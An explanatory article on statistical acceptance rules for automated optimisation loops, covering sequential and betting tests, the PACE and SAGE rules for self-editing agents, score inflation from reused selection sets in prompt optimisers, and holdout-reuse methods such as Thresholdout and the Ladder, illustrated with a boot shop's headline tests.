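*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test early, just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In tests stopped this way, the share of significant results with no real effect behind them rose from 33% to 40%.

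One remedy is to schedule the looks in advance and use a higher threshold. For ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 2.56 standard errors at every look brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%, but the shop then has to keep to its schedule. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed tests that need no schedule. Users may stop whenever they like, for any reason in the data, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. However, *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) notes that such tests detect fewer real effects at a given sample size than tests with planned looks.

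If the prior is right, the expected true gain under a Bayesian threshold depends only on the data so far, regardless of why the shop stopped the test. But the threshold sets no fixed limit on false alarms when there is no effect. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) explains that Bayesian tests instead control the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted changes that are worthless.

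### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test can work as a betting game. The shop pairs each visitor who sees the challenger headline with one who sees the incumbent, and ignores pairs where both click or neither does. If the headlines are equally good, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either one.

The shop starts with an imaginary £1 and bets a fraction λ of its money on the challenger in each remaining pair. With *w* = 1 for a win and *w* = 0 for a loss, the update is

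money ← money × (1 + λ(2*w* − 1))

If λ is one half, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the two headlines are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. The shop accepts the challenger if the money ever reaches £20.

Let *p* be the chance of ever reaching £20 in a fair game that starts with £1. A player who stops there finishes with at least 20*p* pounds on average. Because the player's money never goes below zero, no stopping strategy can raise that average above £1, so *p* is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the shop checks the results. A bar of £1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α.

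If the shop bets half its money each time, a challenger has to win more than 63% of the pairs for the money to grow in the long run. A headline with a true rate of 2.1%, against 2.0% for the incumbent, wins only about 51% of them, so the shop would almost certainly go broke. Betting 2.5% of the money each time suits a gain of that size, and the money would reach £20 after about 240,000 visitors per arm on average, or seven weeks of traffic.

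### PACE

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, used this betting test as the acceptance rule for AI agents that repeatedly edit their own instructions. One decision goes like this:

1. A language model proposes an edit to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent answers the same question under the old and the new instructions. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the question doesn't count.
3. The money, starting at 1, goes up by half if only the new version is right and down by half if only the old one is.
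4. If the money reaches 20, the agent adopts the edit at once. If the questions run out first, it keeps the old instructions.

Testing both versions on the same questions removes the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. The shop can't do the same by showing both headlines to each visitor, because seeing one headline affects how a visitor responds to the other.

The agents ran on small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and solved school mathematics problems. The acceptance rules used the same 40 questions in every round, and ZayxShawn checked each accepted edit on 120 others. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on those 120 did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

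In one experiment the agent started with a deliberately bad instruction, so that removing it was a large, known improvement among many useless edits. The averages over five runs were:

| Model size | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
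| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is within the variation between runs. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it could stop early.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and randomness in the agents' answers made the scores noisy. Greedy acceptance adopted between 13 and 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost nothing despite its pointless edits. PACE accepted at most one edit per three runs.

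Any proper test would provide much of this benefit. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions also accepted only the one real improvement in the first experiment, and fewer than one edit per run in the second. The planted improvement was also very large. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses to reach the threshold of 20, which on 40 questions is a measured gain of 20 points. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them on average, while greedy acceptance recovered all 18. An edit worth 2 or 3 points would have had very little chance of being accepted.

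The guarantee covers each candidate edit separately, so an agent that tries 200 worthless edits can still expect to adopt up to ten of them. Hu and Tang add that the 5% limit applies to one fixed candidate tested on fresh questions, and that it fails if the agent first picks the best of several candidates or reuses its questions from round to round. PACE's experiments reused the questions, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the low false-acceptance rates observed in them.

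### Strict thresholds or many small tests

The argument for a strict threshold is that changes rarely work. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) analysed 2,766 experiments from a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false discoveries, compared with between 28% and 37% at the 10% level.

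Out of 100 changes, 70 do nothing, and 5% of those, or 3.5, will pass the test by luck. If the test detects 15 of the 30 real effects, 3.5 of the 18.5 significant results, or 19%, are false. Even if it detected all 30, the false discovery rate would be 10%. Berman and Van den Bulte recommend considering two-stage designs with several variants, which resemble the select-then-confirm rule.

A false discovery that replaces a headline with an equally good one loses no clicks. In the earlier work on early stopping, Berman and colleagues put the loss from a false discovery at 1.95% of lift, assuming that people stop looking for something better once they think they have found it. An automated loop keeps looking, so most of that loss disappears. Challengers that are actually worse are a bigger risk to the shop, and a false discovery rate based on zero effects doesn't count the damage they do. *Ranking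 by Lifts* (2024) proposes choosing changes by their gains and losses instead, and tests this on 2,766 experiments from the platform Optimizely.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) addresses the separate question of how to divide a fixed amount of traffic among ideas. It argues that if most of the total gain comes from a few huge successes, a company should test more ideas with fewer visitors each, because even a small test can detect a huge success.

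An earlier version, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), has a rough calculation that shows where the boundary lies. Suppose that the chance of an effect larger than *d* falls in proportion to *d*^−*k*, so that a smaller *k* means more extreme effects. A small test reliably finds only effects larger than about seven standard errors, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of visitors, *n*. Adding up the value of all the effects above that limit gives a total proportional to

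*n*^((*k* − 1)/2)

At *k* = 3, the value is proportional to *n*, so splitting one test into two doesn't change the total value. At *k* = 2, a test of half the size keeps 71% of the value, so two of them are worth 1.4 times the original. At *k* = 4, a half-size test keeps only 35%, so splitting loses value.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated *k* at 1.15 for the success rate of searches on Microsoft's Bing, using about 1,500 experiments averaging about 20 million users each. They calculated that running 20% more experiments, each correspondingly smaller, would raise the total gain by about 18.5%. For two measures of long-run engagement, *k* was near 4, which favours large tests. A company that runs small tests because they suit its short-run proxy could therefore be choosing the wrong test size for its ultimate goal.

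These small tests need a strict threshold. In the rough calculation, the company accepts only effects above about five standard errors, and in the exact theory the threshold, measured in standard errors, also rises as tests get smaller. For the shop, a test with 500 visitors per arm has a standard error of 0.89 percentage points, so a headline would have to raise the click-through rate from 2% to about 6.4% to be accepted. Small tests therefore make sense only if the language model occasionally writes a headline that triples the click-through rate.

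The Bing result might also hold for machine-written changes, but the evidence is not encouraging. In Hu and Tang's runs, most of the extreme effects were harmful, and testing a harmful change adds no value if the shop would have rejected it anyway. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the Bing result to smaller or newer products, and point out that faulty experiments can produce outliers that look like huge successes.

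Bandit algorithms, which send more visitors to the leading variants during a test, are useful when the clicks earned during the test matter, as with a headline for a two-day sale. If the winner will stay up for a year, those clicks are a small part of the total, and the accuracy of the final choice matters more. A bandit still needs a rule for deciding whether its winner should replace the incumbent. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because the number of visitors each variant gets depends on earlier results. Jamieson and Jain's *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* presents an algorithm that directs samples to promising variants and controls the false discovery rate whenever the test stops.

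## What goes wrong when the loop repeats

Accepting one bad change does the boot shop little harm. Repetition makes the harm worse, because each round starts from the version accepted in the last one, and the measured gains keep adding up in the program's log.

In an extreme case, the first headline has a true click-through rate of 2%, and every challenger is truly 0.05 percentage points worse than the headline it would replace. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, as before, and the program uses greedy acceptance.

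A challenger gets in if luck raises its measured gain by more than 0.05 points, a quarter of a standard error. That happens 40% of the time. The challengers that get in have an average measured gain of

−0.05 + 0.20 × φ(0.25) / 0.40 ≈ 0.14 points

In 20 rounds the program will accept about eight of them:

| | Per acceptance | After eight acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the log | +0.14 points | +1.1 points |
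| True change | −0.05 points | −0.4 points |

The logged click-through rate has risen from 2% to 3.1%, but the true rate is 1.6%, so the shop has lost a fifth of its clicks.

Hu and Tang prove more generally that if every challenger is worse by the same amount and each round uses fresh data, the true rate falls per round by that amount times the chance of an acceptance, here 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 points. Every accepted challenger still scores higher than the incumbent in its test. The decline is slower with more traffic and faster with more challengers per round. If the shop tests four challengers at a time, with 10,000 visitors for each headline, at least one beats the incumbent 71% of the time, and after 20 rounds the true rate is down to 1.3%.

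This is close to a worst case, because real challengers vary and greedy acceptance slightly favours the better ones. With the spread of 0.10 points assumed earlier, the true rate would fall only to about 1.94% in 20 rounds. The log would show a total gain of 1.3 points, even more than before.

The calculation also keeps the average challenger 0.05 points below the incumbent, however bad the incumbent has become. This assumption is plausible if the language model makes small edits to the current headline. If it writes each headline from scratch, a poor incumbent is easy to beat, so the drift stops.

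The program measures the incumbent again in every round, so the shop could see the raw scores fall from about 2% to about 1.6%. But each score has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points and the fall takes 40 days, so the shop might well attribute the drop to the season.

### When the loop reuses its data

Many loops reuse their selection set, the visitors or test items they use to choose what to keep. A chatbot's developers may score every version on the same list of questions, an advertiser may replay the same logged clicks, and a simulated audience may consist of the same artificial shoppers each time. A live A/B test, by contrast, gets new visitors every round.

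The error in a measured gain is the challenger's luck minus the incumbent's luck. When each round uses new visitors, the incumbent's luck changes every round and averages to zero. On a reused selection set, the incumbent keeps the luck that got it accepted, so a new challenger has to beat that luck as well as the incumbent's real quality. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

The simplest case is a program that stores the incumbent's old score and never measures it again. Suppose the shop has tried 20 challengers against its first headline, with 10,000 visitors for each, and all 21 headlines have a true rate of 2%. The stored score is the highest of the 21, which is 2.26% on average. The next challenger's chances are:

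| Challenger's true rate | Accepted if the shop measures the incumbent again | Accepted if the shop keeps the old score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95% | 40% | 2% |
| 2.00% | 50% | 5% |
| 2.10% | 69% | 15% |

The stored score blocks most real improvements but also nearly all harmful changes, so the shop may be better off with it if most challengers are harmful.

The outcome is less clear when the list of test questions is fixed. A challenger that closely resembles the incumbent may get the same questions right by luck, and it then faces no extra hurdle.

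Theoretical work supports keeping the incumbent's first score instead of measuring it again. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) analysed a keep-if-better program that searches for a string of *n* ones. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a random digit before scoring. Earlier work had shown that such a program becomes impractically slow if it measures the incumbent again at every comparison, unless noise is rarer than roughly (log *n*)/*n*². Antipov and Doerr prove that a program that keeps the first score needs at most about 6*n*² steps, even when noise affects half of all measurements.

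Re-measuring can hurt the search because it gives a good incumbent another chance to score badly, and one low score is enough to lose it. Keeping a falsely high score only delays the search until the program finds a string that really is that good. But keeping old scores works because the changes between versions are typically larger than the noise. In the shop's example, the noise is twice as large as the assumed spread of the headlines, so the theorem gives the shop little reason to stop re-measuring its incumbent.

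### Whole runs with 600 held-out items

Hu and Tang measured what happens over complete runs. They had small Qwen language models rewrite the instruction for a task and then do the task using the rewritten instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). The starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

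In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and produced four rewrites. The best-scoring rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same for the whole run. Hu and Tang also scored each current instruction on 600 held-out items that did not affect the choice. An instruction's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out items.

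In their first, exploratory runs, the mistakes shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied information. For the main study they took the mistakes from a separate pool and wrote down the design and five hypotheses before starting. They ran greedy acceptance eight times in each setting:

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
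|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the loop's final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

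The larger selection set clearly increased the real gain on TREC but made no detectable difference on GSM8K. On Banking77, neither selection set size produced a real gain.

Banking77 with 16 items most closely resembles the shop's bad 20 rounds. The score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. Exploratory runs in the same setting had shown a loss of 5.4 points, and Hu and Tang had predicted another, but the loss didn't replicate. The study is therefore strong evidence that a loop's selection score can rise without real improvement, but much weaker evidence that performance gets worse in the meantime.

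Scores were still inflated when a stronger model wrote the rewrites. When a 14-billion-parameter model proposed instructions for the smallest model, the real gain on TREC with 16 items rose to 26 points, but the final score was still 22 points too high.

### Signs of lock-in

With 16 items, most of the incumbent's inflation relative to the starting instruction built up early. It averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. Hu and Tang compared each acceptance with the prediction of their model for fresh data. First-round acceptances overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. Acceptances against an incumbent that had itself won on the same items overstated it by 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't prove that lock-in caused it.

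One exploratory experiment, on TREC with 64 items, used a new selection set every round. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 rewrites with fresh data, compared with 16 when it reused data. Of the accepted rewrites, 39% were harmful with fresh data and 25% with reuse, and the final gain was 14.4 points with fresh data and 21.3 with reuse. Fresh data thus made the outcome worse, as the drift argument predicts when most rewrites are harmful. However, there were only three runs, and the loops with fresh data also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

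It is less clear whether lock-in blocks real improvements. In the later rounds of loops with 256 items, only 1.7% of rewrites measured better than the incumbent, while 16% did better on the held-out items. But nearly all of those 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement. Only 2.3% were ahead by more than that. The loop may have missed many small improvements, or there may have been hardly any.

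### Stricter acceptance over whole runs

The Bayesian threshold had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision on fresh samples of 16 questions. In the pre-registered study, Hu and Tang tested whether this advantage, or that of select-then-confirm, carries over to whole runs. The table gives the final held-out gains with 16 selection items:

| Model and task | Greedy | 5% significance test | Select, then confirm | Bayesian threshold |
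|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

On average, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (p = 0.19). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the first interval nearly rules out an advantage for the Bayesian threshold. The Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and *s* came from a single pilot run. On TREC, the significance test accepted two rewrites in eight runs with the smaller model and one with the larger, so it missed most of the available improvement.

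One possible explanation is that greedy acceptance on a reused set is already stricter than it looks, because each new candidate must beat the incumbent's inflated score. An additional threshold would then mainly reject useful changes.

This seems to conflict with PACE, the betting test for agents that edit their own instructions. ZayxShawn argues that, although the guarantee covers only single decisions, testing each one at the 5% level curbs the reuse problem "in practice". The supporting experiments include a second arithmetic task and multiple-choice science questions. When no real improvement was available on these tasks, greedy acceptance adopted 12 to 16 edits per run, most of them false, and ended 1 to 3 points lower, while PACE adopted none. In the experiments that included a real improvement, a version of PACE that also corrected for the number of rounds was so strict that it sometimes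 missed that improvement.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks had different improvements available. In PACE's experiments, the agent could find either one very large improvement or none worth having, and a strict rule does well in both cases. TREC had several moderate improvements to find one after another, and a strict test on 16 items can almost never accept them. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, the significance test kept the starting instruction and lost nothing, much as PACE did.

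Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs didn't include PACE, but their exploratory runs included a related betting test, which accepted nothing with 16 items. With 64 items on TREC, it gained 16.0 points with the smaller model, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and 5.9 points with the larger model, compared with 15.4, in three runs each. Gating every decision prevents most false acceptances, but the loop can still end up with a worse instruction than greedy acceptance would have found.

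Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report a much better result for a strict rule. Their loop edits a written guide that an AI agent follows. The acceptance rule compares the old and new guides item by item, counting the wins *w* (items only the new guide solves) and the losses *l* (items only the old one solves). Greedy acceptance requires *w* > *l*. Their rule has three conditions:

- *w* must exceed λ*l*, where λ is at least 1, so that breaking a solved item can count for more than fixing an unsolved one.
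- The wins must outnumber the losses by a statistically significant margin. With λ = 1, eight wins and no losses pass, while five wins and three losses don't.
- The edit may break no more than a set share of the items that the old guide solves.

This rule had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, and beat greedy acceptance by 8.7 points on average. The item-by-item comparison alone accounted for about 6.2 of those points, and adding the significance test contributed the other 2.5. Under greedy acceptance, accepted edits made the agent fail as many as 46% of the items it could previously solve.

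So the more useful part of the rule may be how it handles broken items, which Hu and Tang's rules didn't penalise separately. But Wang and colleagues give no standard errors for the final scores, and they acknowledge that reusing the selection set leaves the error rate over a whole run uncontrolled. Hu and Tang repeated their runs and fixed their plan in advance, so their result is the safer guide for short instructions like theirs.

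### Competent starting points and standard optimisers

A shop that has been trading for years probably already has a decent headline, which is harder to improve than a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang looked at this case with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the loop started from one sentence, practically all of the gain came in the first round. They then restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of those runs. On TREC, only 5% of the new rewrites improved the instruction, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points.

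With 16 selection items, the restarted loops reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but accuracy actually fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were closer to the real ones. The loops reported 5.4 points on TREC, where the real gain was 4.3, and 3.3 points on Banking77, where it was 1.8. These averages cover the four runs planned for each condition, and four more gave similar results.

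Hu and Tang also checked two widely used programs for improving instructions. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction in response to its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and then searches among them. In both, the validation set serves as the selection set.

| Program and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
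|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's reported scores were far too high with 16 items, but the instructions it returned were about as good as with 256. Its budget was 1,000 scored answers in both cases, so the small set allowed about ten times as many rewrites. MIPROv2 had practically the same pool of instructions with both sets, so the small set gave it no extra search to make up for the noise. On TREC, its real gain was twice as large with the large set.

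Other studies from 2026 also found that reported gains shrank on new items but usually did not disappear. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 on others. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected a prompt on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 more, where the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The worst result was in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), where a gain of 15.6 points became a loss of 3.2.

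### Auditing the reported gain

Hu and Tang propose ending a run by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop has never used for selection, and reporting the difference as the gain. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop uses to choose among its rewrites.

For loops with 16 selection items, they compared several estimates of the gain with the result on 300 other held-out items:

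| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The audit removes the bias, but a single audit with 64 items is still off by about 6 points, almost as much as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs. That is accurate enough to detect a report that is 15 points too high, but not to reliably distinguish a gain of 3 points from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a 3-point gain reliably would take a few hundred items.

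Shrinkage looks almost as good on average, but only because its errors cancel out across tasks. Under greedy acceptance, its average error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It corrects for how lucky one rewrite was relative to the others in its round, but not for the luck the incumbent has accumulated on the reused items.

All of these tasks were classification or arithmetic, with a correct answer for every item. Nobody has repeated the study with headlines and live visitors, so applying it to the boot shop is an inference. The statistical argument still applies, since any selection on noisy scores favours lucky ones, but the effects may differ in size. In the 16-item loops, the standard error of a measured gain was very roughly 4 to 11 points, while TREC rewrites in the same round differed by about 7. The shop's noise is larger relative to its assumed spread, which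 suggests its reports could be even less reliable. However, a live test uses new visitors each round, so the results on lock-in apply mainly to content tested on logs, fixed questions or simulated shoppers.

### Two audits of self-improving systems

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on their own answers and shows how much apparent progress comes from measurement noise alone. The researchers put an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluation as the trained ones. Tested twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem each time, the untrained copy seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. With 128 answers per problem, these changes nearly vanished. The study can't test the winner's curse, because its systems have no step that keeps a new version only if it scores better.

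The boot shop can make the same comparison by entering copies of its incumbent as challengers. Greedy acceptance would adopt half of them, and the logged gain after 20 rounds would be about 1.6 points. A logged gain of 1.1 points, as reported for 20 rounds of bad headlines, is therefore not evidence of progress.

One such comparison isn't enough, because the total for 20 rounds of copies would vary by about 0.5 points from one trial to the next. When Xu and colleagues compared the untrained model with itself, a stricter way of counting newly solved problems gave a false-positive rate of zero in one comparison but 5.8% over 110.

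Some of the measured changes were real. As in the SAGE experiments, a higher average hid substantial losses. One self-trained model raised its average accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, but lost 106 problems that it had solved before training. An untrained model typically appears to lose about 8.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. They ran each set-up three times. Note-taking increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. The better of the two note-taking methods raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, which normally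 run roughly from easy to hard, the success rate fell 4.5 points below that of an agent without notes.

Ye and colleagues point to early mistakes that spread as the cause of the lost performance. Selection for high scores doesn't explain it, because these agents kept their notes without any acceptance test. When a map website failed to load, for example, an agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the formula in its notes and used it on later tasks. The earlier the formula entered the notes, the more often the agent relied on it. Giving the note-writing model clearer information about the tasks and the website recovered about 31% of the lost performance, and the rest is unexplained.

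## What held-out evaluation can and cannot catch

Held-out evaluation means measuring a version on something that played no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang's audit did this with 64 unused test questions. With live content, the boot shop has more options:

| What the shop holds out | Error it exposes | A headline that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| New visitors | Luck in the selection test | The winner of ten identical headlines, which scored 2.3% and falls back to 2% |
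| A later period | Gains that fade or depend on the season | "Our brand-new look", once regulars have seen it |
| Another audience | Gains confined to the people in the selection test | "As seen on Instagram", chosen on Instagram traffic and then shown to newsletter readers |
| A separately trained judge | Quirks of the model that supplied the scores | A headline stuffed with a word that one simulated shopper happens to like |
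| A different outcome | Clicks that don't lead to what the shop wants | "Boots up to 70% off", measured by sales |

A separate judge model is useful only where a model, rather than visitors, supplies the scores. If both models learned from the same records, they may share a mistake, and a headline that scores well because of that mistake will still pass.

New visitors remove the bias from the winner's score, but a good headline's small gain can still be lost in the noise.

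### Gains that fade

People often click on something because it is new and stop once they are used to it, which is called a novelty effect. The opposite is a primacy effect, where a change helps only after people have had time to learn it. At Pinterest, a badge feature raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites this case in its account of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms.

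In an automated loop, novelty raises every challenger's score, because regular visitors have already seen the incumbent. If this added 0.10 points during a two-day test, challengers that are truly 0.05 points worse than the incumbent would win 60% of the time instead of 40%.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) suggests detecting this by comparing people who are seeing the change for the first time with people who have seen it often. A gain that shrinks from day to day is weaker evidence, since tests that start on a weekend can show the same pattern. Waiting also works, but *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out that the last measured effect is a fair guide to the long run only if the trend has levelled off. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) offers a way to estimate lasting effects from short tests, but validates it on two long WeChat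 experiments with over a million users each, far more traffic than the shop has.

Running a test for longer seldom changes the launch decision. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, where the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Most of the workshop's participants thought short-run gains rarely become long-run losses. But they named a few exceptions, including changes to signals of content quality, which seem uncomfortably close to what a headline optimiser does.

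### Why a holdout wears out

Suppose the shop also has a chatbot, and its developers set aside 500 customer questions as a holdout. They test each new version on these questions and revise the chatbot if they dislike the result. After 20 versions, they keep the one with the best holdout score.

The holdout is now a second selection set. If all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest score will be 3.3 points too high on average.

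The damage can be much larger when developers combine many small findings from the same holdout. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this with random data. The experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

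One remedy is to strictly limit how held-out results are used. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) counts any held-out result that guides a later revision as feedback, and requires fresh held-out data for that revision. *SoL-Pi* (2026), an automated search for cheaper ways to run AI agents, freezes the candidate and the acceptance rule before the held-out test. If the candidate fails, the loop rejects it and does no further tuning on the result. But if the developers start another search in response to the rejection, they have still learned something from the holdout.

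### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues limit how much each check reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the optimiser and the holdout. For the chatbot it would work like this:

1. The shop splits its questions at random into a selection set, which the optimiser may study freely, and a holdout, which only Thresholdout can read.
2. The optimiser submits a version, and Thresholdout computes its score on both sets.
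3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points with a little random noise added, Thresholdout returns the selection-set score. The optimiser learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of failures. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Here the noise hides the quirks of individual questions, which an optimiser would otherwise overfit to. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though the accuracy it reported was off by up to 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

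With a large enough holdout, every answer is close to the true value with high probability, no matter how the optimiser chose its versions. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the number of failures can grow almost as fast as the square of that size. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the exact conditions and describes a one-sided variant that uses its budget only when the selection-set score is too high, which is the error that matters here.

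To check 100 versions to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten failures, the shop would need about 1.4 billion held-out items under the theorem's constants. A standard bound would require about 41,000 if the shop had fixed the 100 versions in advance. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones. Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution for a small business, but the business can't rely on its guarantee.

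### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions again and again to improve their place on a public leaderboard. The optimiser sees only the best score so far. Applied to the chatbot, with a best score of 80% and a step of 2 points:

1. The optimiser submits a version, and the Ladder scores it on the holdout without showing the result.
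2. If the score beats 80% by more than 2 points, the Ladder releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. A score of 82.6% appears as 82%.
3. Otherwise the Ladder shows 80% again. A version that scored 81.5% looks the same as one that scored 40%.

With *n* holdout items and *k* submissions, the released score is, with high probability, within an error of order

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the best true score among all the submissions. Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, the optimiser can submit a great many versions. The guarantee covers only the best score, and the Ladder gives no estimate for the other versions.

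On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With *n* = 4,000 hidden answers and *k* = 1,000 random submissions, the vote should appear about 61% accurate. Under the Ladder, the error stayed within the amount expected from picking the luckiest random submission, about 2.6 points here.

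The right step size is hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically. A new submission has to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference. They call this test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings barely changed. Since that competition had little overfitting, the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm to honest entrants. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the attack.

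Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an even stricter version of the Ladder on AI agents that design machine-learning models, telling them only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

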